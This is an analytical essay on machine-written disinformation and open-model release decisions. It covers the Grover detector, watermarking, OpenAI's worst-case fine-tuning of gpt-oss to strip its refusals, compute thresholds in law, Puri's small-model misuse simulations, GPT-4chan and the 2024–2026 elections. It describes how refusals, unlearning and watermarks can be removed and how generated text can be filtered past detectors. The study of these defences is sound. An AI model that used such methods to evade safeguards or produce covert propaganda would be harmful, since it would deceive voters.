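*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, is the best-known attempt to defend against machine-written propaganda by publishing a generator. It describes Grover, a model that writes a complete news article with its headline, date, authors and website. A user can specify any of these and have Grover write the rest, for example by choosing a newspaper and a headline that links vaccines to autism. The team copied GPT-2's design in three sizes and trained the models on 120 gigabytes of news. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, took two weeks and about $25,000 of computing to train, and collecting the data cost another $10,000.

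Crowd workers then rated 100 articles from each of four groups: real news, human-written propaganda, and Grover's version of each. Grover's news scored below the real news, but its propaganda scored higher than the human-written propaganda, averaging 2.42 out of 3 for trustworthiness against 2.19. The workers were judging whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which is largely a matter of style, so they could have rated an article highly without believing it.

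To test detection, the team trained several programs on 5,000 Grover articles and 5,000 human ones, then used them to classify new articles as machine-written or human-written. The programs included BERT, a Google model for analysing text, and fastText, a simpler program that uses short sequences of words.

| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy against the largest Grover |
|---|---|---|
| Grover, largest | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
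| Grover, medium | 355 million | 79.5% |
| Grover, smallest | 124 million | 71.3% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 68.0% |
| fastText | 11 million | 63.8% |
| Guessing | none | 50.0% |

At equal size, Grover beat GPT-2 by about nine points, and using the largest Grover added another twelve. Zellers and colleagues explain the first advantage by the way Grover picks words. At each step it discards the least likely words and chooses among the rest, which together account for a share p of the total probability. People do not write under this restriction. The chance that a human text of n words would happen to obey it throughout is roughly

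pⁿ

With p at 0.96, a 100-word passage sampled from Grover without the cutoff would have under a 2% chance of containing none of the unlikely words that the cutoff excludes. A detector that ranks words as Grover does can detect that these words never appear, while BERT ranks words differently and misses some of the pattern.

Zellers and colleagues argued that keeping generators private would leave the public with little recourse against attackers who trained their own. They initially sent the larger models' weights to researchers who asked by email, and published them for everyone several months later.

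The 92% result depends on an unusually well-equipped defender. The best detector started as a slightly earlier copy of the generator, from the same training run. A defender has such a copy when propagandists use a published model unchanged, but not when they train or heavily fine-tune their own. Defenders may also have few examples to learn from. When the detector was trained on 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover, plus articles from the medium model, accuracy was about 78%. Without the medium model's articles, accuracy was no better than chance.

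Publishing the detector also helps attackers, who can run their articles through it and post only those it misses. Shevlane and Dafoe report that Grover's team tried this and found the remaining articles harder to catch, unless the detector could train on many of them. Sharing the weights by email had already given interested defenders most of the benefit. Full publication extended it to defenders who had not asked for the weights or had not qualified to receive them, but it also gave every propagandist a copy to test articles against.

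### Detection since Grover

Short texts proved harder to classify. *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) cites work by Adelani and colleagues in which neither Grover nor GPT-2 could accurately recognise machine-written product reviews. One possible reason is that, by the word-choice formula, a person's 20-word review has about a 44% chance of containing no word that Grover would have discarded, so the absence of such words is only weak evidence that a machine wrote the review. Many posts in an influence operation are equally short. For news articles, the 2020 paper tried another approach, looking for mismatches between an article's text and its images and captions.

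Developers have since tried to watermark text as they generate it. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, which matching software can later recognise. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes new watermarking and detection tools as useful when companies apply them consistently. It adds that companies often do not, and that fairly simple editing can remove, damage or forge the marks.

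Even a good detector identifies machine writing rather than deception. Zellers and colleagues noted in 2019 that some websites already published truthful articles written by software, and many honest people now use AI to draft or translate. A platform that removed all machine-written posts would remove theirs too. Grover's success remains good evidence that a defender with the attacker's exact model has an advantage, but it is weak evidence that publishing generators protects the public from propaganda.

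### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor and colleagues checked misuse studies against their six-step method for estimating marginal risk, including one by Musser (2023) on the cost of machine-written propaganda. The middle column below shows the same steps applied to the campaign against the trade agreement.

| Step | The trade-agreement campaign | How fully Musser covered it |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A contractor uses a new open model to write covert posts in the voters' language | Fully |
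| Describe the existing risk | Paid writers and older models can already produce such posts | Partly: examples of past campaigns, but little on their effect |
| Describe existing defences | Platforms close false accounts, and hosted services can ban the contractor | Mentioned, without testing how well they work |
| Look for evidence of added risk | Compare how many posts survive, and how many voters change their minds, with and without the new model | Lower writing costs, but nothing on demand, effect or the cost of distribution |
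| Ask how easily defenders could adapt | Platforms could look for accounts that behave alike, whatever they write | Partly: the cost of evading monitoring, but not what platforms could do |
| State the uncertainties | The contractor's skill, the language, and the price of human writers | Fully |

The fourth step is the hardest for disinformation. Researchers can quickly measure the price of a thousand posts, but they can't easily measure how many votes the posts changed, let alone how many would have changed if people had written them. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it has not shown that open models add risk. By the same reasoning, the absence of a study showing added risk does not show that a release is safe.

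The method is also limited by design. It does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, covers only kinds of harm that people have already thought of, and cannot make developers and platforms act together.

Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ignore the excuse that a publication adds only a little to what is already available, and to choose a rule for the whole field. But Kapoor and colleagues treat what is already available as the proper baseline. Their baseline is the more accurate guide for one developer deciding about one model, because withholding a model that duplicates existing tools takes no capability away from anyone. A regulator or standards body has more reason to follow Shevlane and Dafoe, since it can influence whether the next ten models are released at all.

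### Limiting misuse before the weights go out

Developers of open models cannot ban a user or correct a filter after release, so they have to act earlier. One method is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences available and cite studies in which filtered models resisted harmful fine-tuning without losing ability on unrelated tasks. Removing knowledge after training has been less effective. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers can reverse it by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples.

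Filtering training data does not stop a user from pasting the missing information into a request or letting the model look it up. Results also vary with how much data a developer removes. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, its open-weight models of August 2025, it filtered hazardous content and cut several biology datasets by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with a similar OpenAI model that had not had the same cut. The two performed about equally on biology, and the paper concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". Because OpenAI removed only about half of those datasets, the result does not contradict studies that removed far more.

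Filtering is unlikely to help much against disinformation. Thinking Machines expects it to work where a skill depends on particular documents, such as laboratory protocols. A language model can learn persuasive writing from almost everything it is trained on, including advertisements, speeches, sermons and ordinary arguments. Bengio and colleagues likewise report signs that filtering works better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text.

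Another method is to deliberately make a model more dangerous and test it before release. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers considered an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for obeying unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, while keeping its general abilities. They then trained it further on biology, with web browsing, and on hacking exercises, and compared it with OpenAI's closed o3 model and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The altered gpt-oss generally performed worse than o3 and added little to what open models could already do, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

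Testing a model after harmful training is much better than checking whether the released version refuses bad requests, because an attacker can remove the refusals. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same harmful training as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overstated what gpt-oss added. They also tested only biology and cybersecurity, so their results don't show how well a fine-tuned gpt-oss would run a network of fake commentators.

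Thinking Machines followed a similar procedure for Inkling. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that release would probably not add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company also proposes a stage between hosted access and publication, in which users can fine-tune a model that stays on the provider's servers. The provider keeps a host's usual controls, but users can draw out more of the model's harmful abilities by fine-tuning than by ordinary requests. Thinking Machines does not promise to publish every model.

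### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

In 2026 Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI published a fuller procedure for such decisions. In it, Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge a model on four dimensions. Deployment environment is where people will run the model and under what rules. Threat source is who or what could cause harm. Enabling capability is the most a skilled team could get out of the weights by altering them, rather than what the released version does. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover.

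A model crosses a risk threshold when the environment, the threats and the capability together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues would treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because anyone can run and alter an open model. Under their three-zone scheme, developers publish the weights of green models, restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and suspend the release of red ones. They take their red lines from a companion framework, which includes large-scale persuasion and manipulation.

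Developers judge the four dimensions together, with no formula or separate test for each, so one who wants to publish has a good deal of room to rate a model green. Resilience is especially hard to judge for disinformation. Tse and colleagues accept that a model may be tolerable in one society and not in another, but people in other countries can download it too. A developer in a country with strong newspapers and alert platforms would also have to consider voters in countries with neither.

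A company that hosts a model can add a watermark or digital tag to everything the model produces, to show where the content came from. Someone who runs the weights privately can leave the label out, and can remove any marking built into the weights by fine-tuning or editing them. Tse and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce labelling on open-weight models, and that this makes large-scale persuasion cheaper and harder to trace. They still consider watermarks useful for studying how AI-made content spreads. But a propagandist can choose the unlabelled version, so readers can't infer from a missing label who or what wrote a post.

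## The view that small or little-known models are safe to release

Most AI research never goes through a review like Z.AI's. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to open models whose risky abilities are close to the best available, to avoid slowing down other releases. Researchers who release other models usually judge the risk themselves. Some conclude that a small or obscure model is safe to publish. They reason that few people will notice it and that anyone planning harm can already get a more capable one.

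### What researchers write about their own models

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began asking authors for a statement of their paper's broader impact. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) cites a finding that most of these statements were about 100 words long. The conference later switched to a checklist, in which it asks authors what safeguards they have put on any model or dataset with a high risk of misuse. Authors who see no such risk can answer "N/A" and add a line of explanation.

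Some of these explanations rely on size. *Underscoring the Problem* (2026), a study of one component of language models, states that its models, with 130 to 340 million parameters, "pose no high risk for misuse". This claim is easy to believe because the models are about as large as the two smallest versions of GPT-2, which have been public since 2019. The researchers also released no models, which would have been enough to justify the claim.

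*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) makes a similar claim about models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, twice the size of the full GPT-2. The training data matters more than the size here, because the largest model was trained only on artificial mathematics problems and so never learned to write a news article. The argument is weaker for the study's other models, because some were also trained on filtered web text.

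Other authors compare the risks of their work with those of existing tools. *Library Learning Doesn't*, a 2024 paper that tested altered versions of two public systems, says that neither has a higher risk of misuse than the public language model it runs on. *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), for which researchers deliberately generated disinformation articles, argues that withholding the articles would not reduce the risk, because bad actors could easily test models themselves and ChatGPT could produce every text in the paper for about $10.

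*Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models* (2025) attributes most of AI's risks to the most powerful models and concludes that its own work adds little risk, except perhaps by spreading capabilities to more people. That exception is large, because the paper aims to make small models reason better. *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite view of similar work and warns that the properties that make compact models attractive "also lower barriers to misuse".

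The argument that few people will notice the work appears in none of these statements. Researchers have reason to leave it out of a paper they hope others will read. It fits better in a private discussion about whether to upload a model.

### Why size and obscurity might protect

The argument from size starts with a regularity in how models learn. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's error in predicting text falls steadily as developers spend more computation on training it:

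error ∝ compute^−0.05

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about 11%, so a model trained with a thousandth of another model's compute would have an error about 41% higher and would usually be worse at most tasks. The contractor campaigning against the trade agreement could rent a much larger open model for a few dollars, so he or she has little reason to look for a university group's small one.

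This comparison assumes that the propagandist can use the larger model. Someone who wants to work offline on a laptop has to choose among small models, so a slightly better one may be a real gain. Small models are weaker, but more people can run and alter them. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced groups.

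The argument from obscurity has a basis in philosophy. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defined an attention hazard as the risk created by drawing attention to potent ideas or data, even when they are already "known". Someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, and a public warning about the best ones shortens the search. On this reasoning, a researcher who uploads a model quietly creates less risk than one who announces how dangerous it is.

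*Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026) raises the same concern about sensitive material in the files that scientists upload with their papers. This material may go unnoticed among millions of files until a researcher builds a tool to find it or publishes examples that show others where to look.

Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary may infer that the idea is valuable. GPT-2 gives this some support. Solaiman and colleagues attributed some of the early discussion of misusing the model to media attention, and that discussion later declined. Attention hazards are therefore a reason for authors to keep quiet, but also a reason to expect that conspicuously withholding a model will attract the people it is meant to stop.

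### How the law uses training compute

Lawmakers also use size to decide which models need closer oversight. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

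The threshold also limits the Act's exemptions for open-source models. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and to businesses building on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk lose the exemption, so European law is more lenient towards open releases of smaller models.

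A model's training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, which can be used to estimate whether the threshold covers it. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those parameters count.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens of training text | Training operations | Above the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | No |
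| DeepSeek v3 | 37 billion of 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

A 30-billion-parameter model would have to be trained on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, so nearly every small model falls below it. Fine-tuning rarely changes this, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

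The US states of California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Only a few models exceeded that threshold in mid-2026, but analysts expected about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

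California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Some Illinois provisions also start in January 2027, but Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) explains that developers do not have to publish safety frameworks or hire outside auditors until 2028. In New York, the count includes any fine-tuning the developer does later, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). All three states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

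New York's frontier AI law, as first signed, also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). Distillation transfers some of the large model's ability to a smaller one at a fraction of the cost. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that legislators removed the clause on distilled models when they amended the law to resemble California's.

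The state laws mainly cover catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A covert campaign against a trade agreement would rarely qualify, whatever model the contractor used. The EU's code of practice for developers counts harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but only for models that the Act classes as posing such risks. Falling below either threshold therefore exempts a model from review but doesn't show that it would pass.

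### Cheap filter or poor proxy

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) argue that regulators should first use training compute to choose which models to examine, and then rely on other evidence, such as tests of dangerous abilities, to decide what precautions to require. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, but can test its abilities only once the model exists. Training compute is also easy to calculate, outsiders can check it against the hardware used, and models trained with more of it are generally more capable.

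There is a strong case for filtering which models get tested, because there are so many. Hugging Face hosted about 2.7 million in February 2026. Even at $1,000 per model, testing them all would cost $2.7 billion, and most of that would be spent on models that nobody uses.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work. Hooker points out that Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, an open model released months earlier. Falcon had more than 20 times as many parameters and, by a rule-of-thumb estimate, took about five times as much compute to train. Better data, better post-training and more computation at run time can improve a model without raising its training compute much. Hooker recommends adjusting thresholds as the field changes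 and combining them with other measures of risk.

These positions are closer than they seem, because Heim and Koessler do not treat compute as proof of safety. A compute filter suits harms that only the strongest models make possible, but it is much less useful for harms that a modest model can already help with. Hooker's examples suggest that there will be more of these. Whether disinformation is one of them depends partly on how much a model's size affects its ability to persuade.

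### Puri's simulations of past campaigns

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) examined what people could do with models of fewer than 30 billion parameters. Puri, a researcher at the RAND research institute, first collected scores for more than 5,000 open language models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. Each score was the model's average on six tests covering reasoning, mathematics, scientific knowledge and following instructions.

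Puri then looked at how large a model had to be to beat a given score at different dates. To limit the influence of unusual models, the study did not use the smallest successful model but the size below which a quarter of the successful ones fell. For a score of 35%, this size dropped about tenfold in a year, probably between 2024 and 2025. If that rate continued, the size needed after n years would be

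starting size ÷ 10ⁿ

A result that once took 70 billion parameters would take 7 billion a year later, and the model would fit on a laptop. But the trend may partly reflect who used the leaderboard. If people submitted more small fine-tuned models over time, the recorded size would fall even if the best small models did not improve.

The second part of the study estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat past misuse with small models. Puri broke four cases into individual texts, images and audio clips.

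| Case | What Puri simulated |
|---|---|
| Automated accounts in the Brexit debate | 50,000–100,000 short posts over 15–30 days |
| Email fraud against the technology company Ubiquiti in 2015, with losses of over $46 million | 2,500–25,000 emails over 15–30 days |
| DeepNude, a 2019 program that made fake nude images | 75,000–150,000 images over 50–100 days |
| Telephone fraud with a cloned voice | A spoken reply within one or two seconds |

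Puri measured how much computation each kind of output required on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and ran many simulations with different model sizes and quantities of output. Puri then widened the ranges tenfold in each direction to allow for missing steps and more efficient methods. Much of the range for every case fell within the capacity of a single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip. Ten V100s, which Puri priced at "mere thousands of dollars" second-hand, could handle the highest estimates.

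A simple calculation supports the result for the Brexit posts. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the most demanding version, before Puri widened the range, would need

100,000 posts × 100 tokens × 2 × 30 billion parameters = 6 × 10¹⁷ operations

A V100 running at a tenth of its top speed could write all the posts in about 13 hours, if the operator compressed the model to fit in the chip's memory. A much larger model could write them for $44 at GLM-5.2's price of $4.40 per million tokens. Computing power would not have been a serious obstacle with either model.

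Puri also considered whether governments could stop such campaigns by restricting smaller amounts of computing power. Puri compared them with five ordinary uses of AI and concluded that all five needed more computation, but the paper's own figures overlap. The Brexit posts needed between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁷ operations before Puri widened the range. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins took 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸, and training a recommendation system took 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹. But the paper lists only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ for a day of call-centre transcription, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ for screening a company's email.

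The email figure also contains an arithmetic mistake. A thousand employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each would produce 10 million tokens, but the paper uses 800,000. The correct total would raise the estimate to about 10¹⁶ operations, the low end of the range for the Brexit posts.

The overlap still supports Puri's conclusion about policy. A limit strict enough to stop the botnet would also stop the protein researchers. This argument applies to controls on chips or the use of computing power. It applies less to the EU and state thresholds, which count the operations used to train a model, because none of Puri's simulated campaigns involves training one. Lowering those thresholds would bring more developers under the law without restricting what people do with models that are already public.

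The study has other limits. Puri acknowledges that developers can tune models to do well on familiar tests, so a higher score may not mean a more useful model. Puri also assumed that models under 30 billion parameters write well enough to carry out the campaigns, and called this "not totally proven". The simulations show that a small model could produce 100,000 posts in time, but they do not show whether anyone would believe the posts or whether the accounts posting them would stay active.

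Some of Puri's evidence that AI misuse is rising comes from companies that sell protection against it. The email-security firm SlashNext reported a 1,265% rise in phishing in the year after October 2022. McAfee found that a quarter of the American adults it surveyed had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. Neither figure shows which models the criminals used, and Puri notes that such details rarely become public. The study is good evidence that computing power does not protect against these campaigns, but much weaker evidence that small models are causing them.

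### How little attention most models get

Most uploaded models remain obscure. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 967,002 models on Hugging Face that were at least six months old and large enough that they probably contained real weights. Only 66,909, about 7%, had two or more likes. In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) reported that more than 90% of models get 15 or fewer downloads a month.

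An older study, *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024), found the same pattern among models that sort text into categories. Of the 45,588 models it counted, 46 received about 95% of the downloads in a month. More than 60% were not downloaded at all.

Download counts are only a rough measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (2026) notes that automated systems inflate them by downloading the same model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it for thousands of customers adds only one. The report nevertheless found that downloads follow the same trends as other available data on use. Kahana and colleagues also write that 0.0015% of models account for 95% of downloads. That would be about 30 models, which is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's finding that the top 200 account for about half.

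Kahana and colleagues tested more than 2,000 fine-tuned versions of four popular models and found that some little-used versions clearly outperformed the popular ones. One rarely downloaded version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 96.0% of a set of mathematics problems correctly, compared with 83.2% for the best popular version. Over 90% of these "hidden gems" had no documentation of what they were good at.

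These were exceptions, however. A randomly chosen version of Llama 3.1 8B scored about 60% across all the tests, while the best official version scored 71%. So someone who picks an obscure model at random will usually get a worse one, which supports the view that most such models add little risk.

A determined person can do better than choosing a model at random. Kahana and colleagues developed a search that gives every candidate a few questions, quickly drops the weak ones and spends the remaining questions on the best. With an average of 50 questions per model, it typically found one of the best few in each family. The method relies on questions whose answers software can mark. Propaganda has no correct answers to check against, so the contractor would have to judge the posts personally or trust another model to judge them.

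### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a model called GPT-4chan that quickly became well known, losing any protection obscurity might have given it. He had made it by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on several years of posts from /pol/, a 4chan message board known for racist and extremist content. GPT-4chan imitated the board's users well enough for Kilcher to call it "The most horrible model on the internet". Bots running the model wrote more than 30,000 posts on the board over a few days, half of them within 24 hours.

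Kilcher published a video about the experiment, put the weights on Hugging Face and released code for running the model on a server, but not the code for the bots. According to The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, the model was downloaded more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face removed access. The video had about 143,000 views by then. Hundreds of researchers later signed a statement condemning the deployment.

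Kilcher defended the release of GPT-4chan in *Decision to Post*, a discussion that KCramer opened on the model's Hugging Face page. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, had argued that only registered researchers should have access. In reply, Kilcher asked for an example of harm that GPT-4chan made possible and that GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words" did not. The same argument about existing tools appears in many impact statements, but here Kilcher used it to defend a model built to be offensive.

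The Gradient answered that GPT-4chan was ready to produce hate speech, whereas someone starting from GPT-J would first have to collect data and fine-tune the model. GPT-4chan therefore saved some work, but only a limited amount, because the dataset and GPT-J were both public. Programmers who could write a bot but knew little about AI gained the most, since they could skip the training. Nobody in the discussion measured the difference. One commenter gave GPT-4chan four harmless prompts and got extreme replies to three, but did not try the same prompts on GPT-J.

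Hugging Face at first kept the model available, with warnings and without the tool for trying it on the web page. It then quickly released a feature for restricting downloads, and finally disabled access. When a user complained about losing access, another posted links to copies on GitHub and the Internet Archive, and later said the copies were there because the model should be allowed. Hugging Face restricted the model too late to contain it, and the restriction gave its opponents a reason to keep the copies available.

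GPT-4chan is an unusual example of a little-known model because its author publicised it to a large audience. Later models of the same kind show how much the publicity mattered. frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, a 7-billion-parameter model, was trained from a newer and stronger base model on more than 2 million discussions from the same board. Its developers allow only approved researchers to download it, and its page showed six downloads in the previous month. *GPT4chan-8B*, published by the user v2ray and trained on other 4chan boards, had two likes about two months after the first upload. Neither caused anything like the 2022 controversy, although both probably write more fluently than the original.

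### Comparing tools and predicting attention

Before releasing a model, an author can test the claim that it is no better than existing tools. The university group could give its fine-tuned variant and the best free model of similar size the same 100 requests for opinion columns, shuffle the results, and ask editors which columns a propagandist could post after a light edit. If editors chose 60 of the variant's columns and 58 of the free model's, the variant would add little. If they chose 60 and 20, a propagandist using the variant would need only a third as many drafts for each usable column.

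The comparison has to cover the abilities that matter to the attacker. Solaiman and colleagues noted in 2019 that it was unclear how to compare two models' potential for misuse when they had different strengths. Grover wrote believable news more reliably than GPT-2, but GPT-2's broader training might have made it easier to misuse in other ways. A group that tests only English columns could miss that its variant is unusually good in the neighbouring country's language, which is the ability the contractor most needs.

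Whether a little-known model goes unnoticed depends on what other people do. As with leaks from a gated download, the risk grows with every recipient. If each person who downloads a model has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of reposting it somewhere prominent, six downloads a month give about a 7% chance of a repost in the first year. At the same rate, GPT-4chan's 1,400 downloads give about a 75% chance. The developer can keep downloads low by staying quiet, but cannot stop a popular video, a critic's warning or a forum recommendation from increasing them overnight.

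The two claims also hold up differently over time. A model that was no better than the public alternatives at release usually falls further behind as they improve. Its obscurity becomes less certain, because the weights stay online and a single prominent mention can make the model widely known, even years later.

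## The view that distribution, not text generation, limits disinformation

Some scholars of misinformation doubt that even a much better text generator would help propagandists, because they think propagandists already have plenty of text and too few people willing to read it. On this view, a new model changes little whether its developer hides it, publishes it or makes it ten times larger. Researchers who argue that a small model adds nothing to existing tools don't usually go this far, since they accept that a much better one might.

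### Supply, demand and attention

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that additional false stories will spread only if such stories were scarce before or if people wanted more than they could find. Neither seems to be true. False stories were already easy to make, and most went unnoticed. The average internet user sees very little misinformation, while a small and very active group consumes most of it. These people are more partisan or more distrustful of institutions than others. They have no special access to false stories but seek them out, and they can already find as many as they want.

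Voters also have limited time to read. If the contractor campaigning against the trade agreement publishes 10,000 columns instead of 100, most of the extra columns will compete for that time with one another, or with other material that the same readers would have agreed with anyway.

AI might instead make each falsehood more convincing. Simon and colleagues reply that most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see the improved version. They add that journalists can use AI too. Because people read far more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it raises the appeal of reliable news to offset the gain in reliable news. For example, if 2 of every 100 articles a voter reads are misleading, a 10% increase in both kinds adds 0.2 misleading articles and 9.8 reliable ones. But this comparison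 doesn't measure harm, and the voter still reads more misleading articles than before.

Text generators do not improve the advertising systems that decide who sees personalised propaganda. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that tailoring political messages has small effects. Later persuasion experiments tested this with newer models.

They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies. They also set aside the possibility that chatbots could befriend people at scale and then mislead them, calling it "entirely speculative" in 2023. That omission matters more now that AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks on their own, have improved.

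### AI in the 2024 elections

Elections around the world in 2024 provided some evidence. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in a database kept by WIRED magazine. In 39 cases, nobody was trying to deceive. For instance, a Californian candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retribution.

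For each of the other 39 cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what similar content would have cost without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or voice actor. The estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found that false claims about the US election used "cheap fakes", such as slowed or selectively cut video, seven times as often as AI. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used a separate database and also found that deceptive deepfakes were only a fraction of the total, even during elections.

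In one of the best-known deceptive cases, people in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden told them not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reported that the audio took 20 minutes and $1 to make. The consultant who commissioned it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. A human impersonator would have cost more than $1, but the difference would have been tiny compared with the fine.

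These counts are weaker evidence about text. A journalist can recognise a deepfake of a president but has little reason to suspect a well-written comment, so the databases probably miss most covert AI writing. The cost comparison also holds only for single items. A few hundred dollars is cheap for one video, but at that price 100,000 comments would cost tens of millions.

In 2024, researchers at Clemson University found a campaign on X that used language models to write political posts. According to Adnkronos' *X уже несколько месяцев находится под наплывом армии ботов, поддерживающих республиканцев*, at least 686 accounts wrote more than 130,000 posts this way, mostly supporting Republicans. The accounts had few followers, so they replied to popular posts to reach more people.

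Campaigns have used AI much more since 2024, so the 2024 counts are a poor guide to how common it is now. The Wesleyan Media Project identified 220 AI-generated political advertisements worth over $137 million before the 2026 US midterms, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026). But the advertisements averaged more than $600,000 each, and if most of that paid for airtime, reaching voters still cost more than making the advertisements.

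### Costs at each stage of an operation

*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on AI misuse, from false articles to comments, invented personas and fake engagement. A text generator saves much more work at some stages of a disinformation campaign than at others.

| Stage | What a text generator makes cheaper | What the contractor still needs |
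|---|---|---|
| Planning | Summaries and translations of local debates | Judgement about which voters and grievances matter |
| Content | Posts, articles and replies in many wordings | Someone to check the results |
| Accounts | Biographies and harmless filler posts | Phone numbers, disguised connections, and accounts old enough to look genuine |
| Distribution | Fresh replies under popular posts | Advertising, influencers or real followers |
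| Effect on the audience | Perhaps messages that suit each reader better | Readers who pay attention and are open to the message |

The saving depends on how much of the budget went on writing:

cost per voter reached = (writing + accounts + promotion) ÷ voters reached

Suppose the contractor spends $5,000 on writing and $45,000 on accounts and promotion to reach 200,000 voters, or 25 cents per voter. If the text were free, the cost would fall to 22.5 cents per voter. A tool that instead halved the cost of accounts and promotion would save more than four times as much.

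A Russian operation in October 2026 shows how much distribution can matter. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes two fake videos about a US Senate candidate, probably made with AI, that appeared on a month-old X account with few followers. Fifteen suspected bots shared the post immediately. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings reposted one of the videos, which had roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours of being posted. The new account and the bots would probably not have reached so many people alone, though the total does not show how many views each account brought. Researchers say that Russian operators increasingly pay influencers for such reposts.

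Meta found some use of generative AI in every covert influence network described in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), but the networks' audiences differed enormously.

| Network's origin | How it sought an audience | Spending on Meta ads | Followers on Facebook pages / Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | A fake think tank with AI-generated analysts, including videos of them | $6,400 | 200 / 200 |
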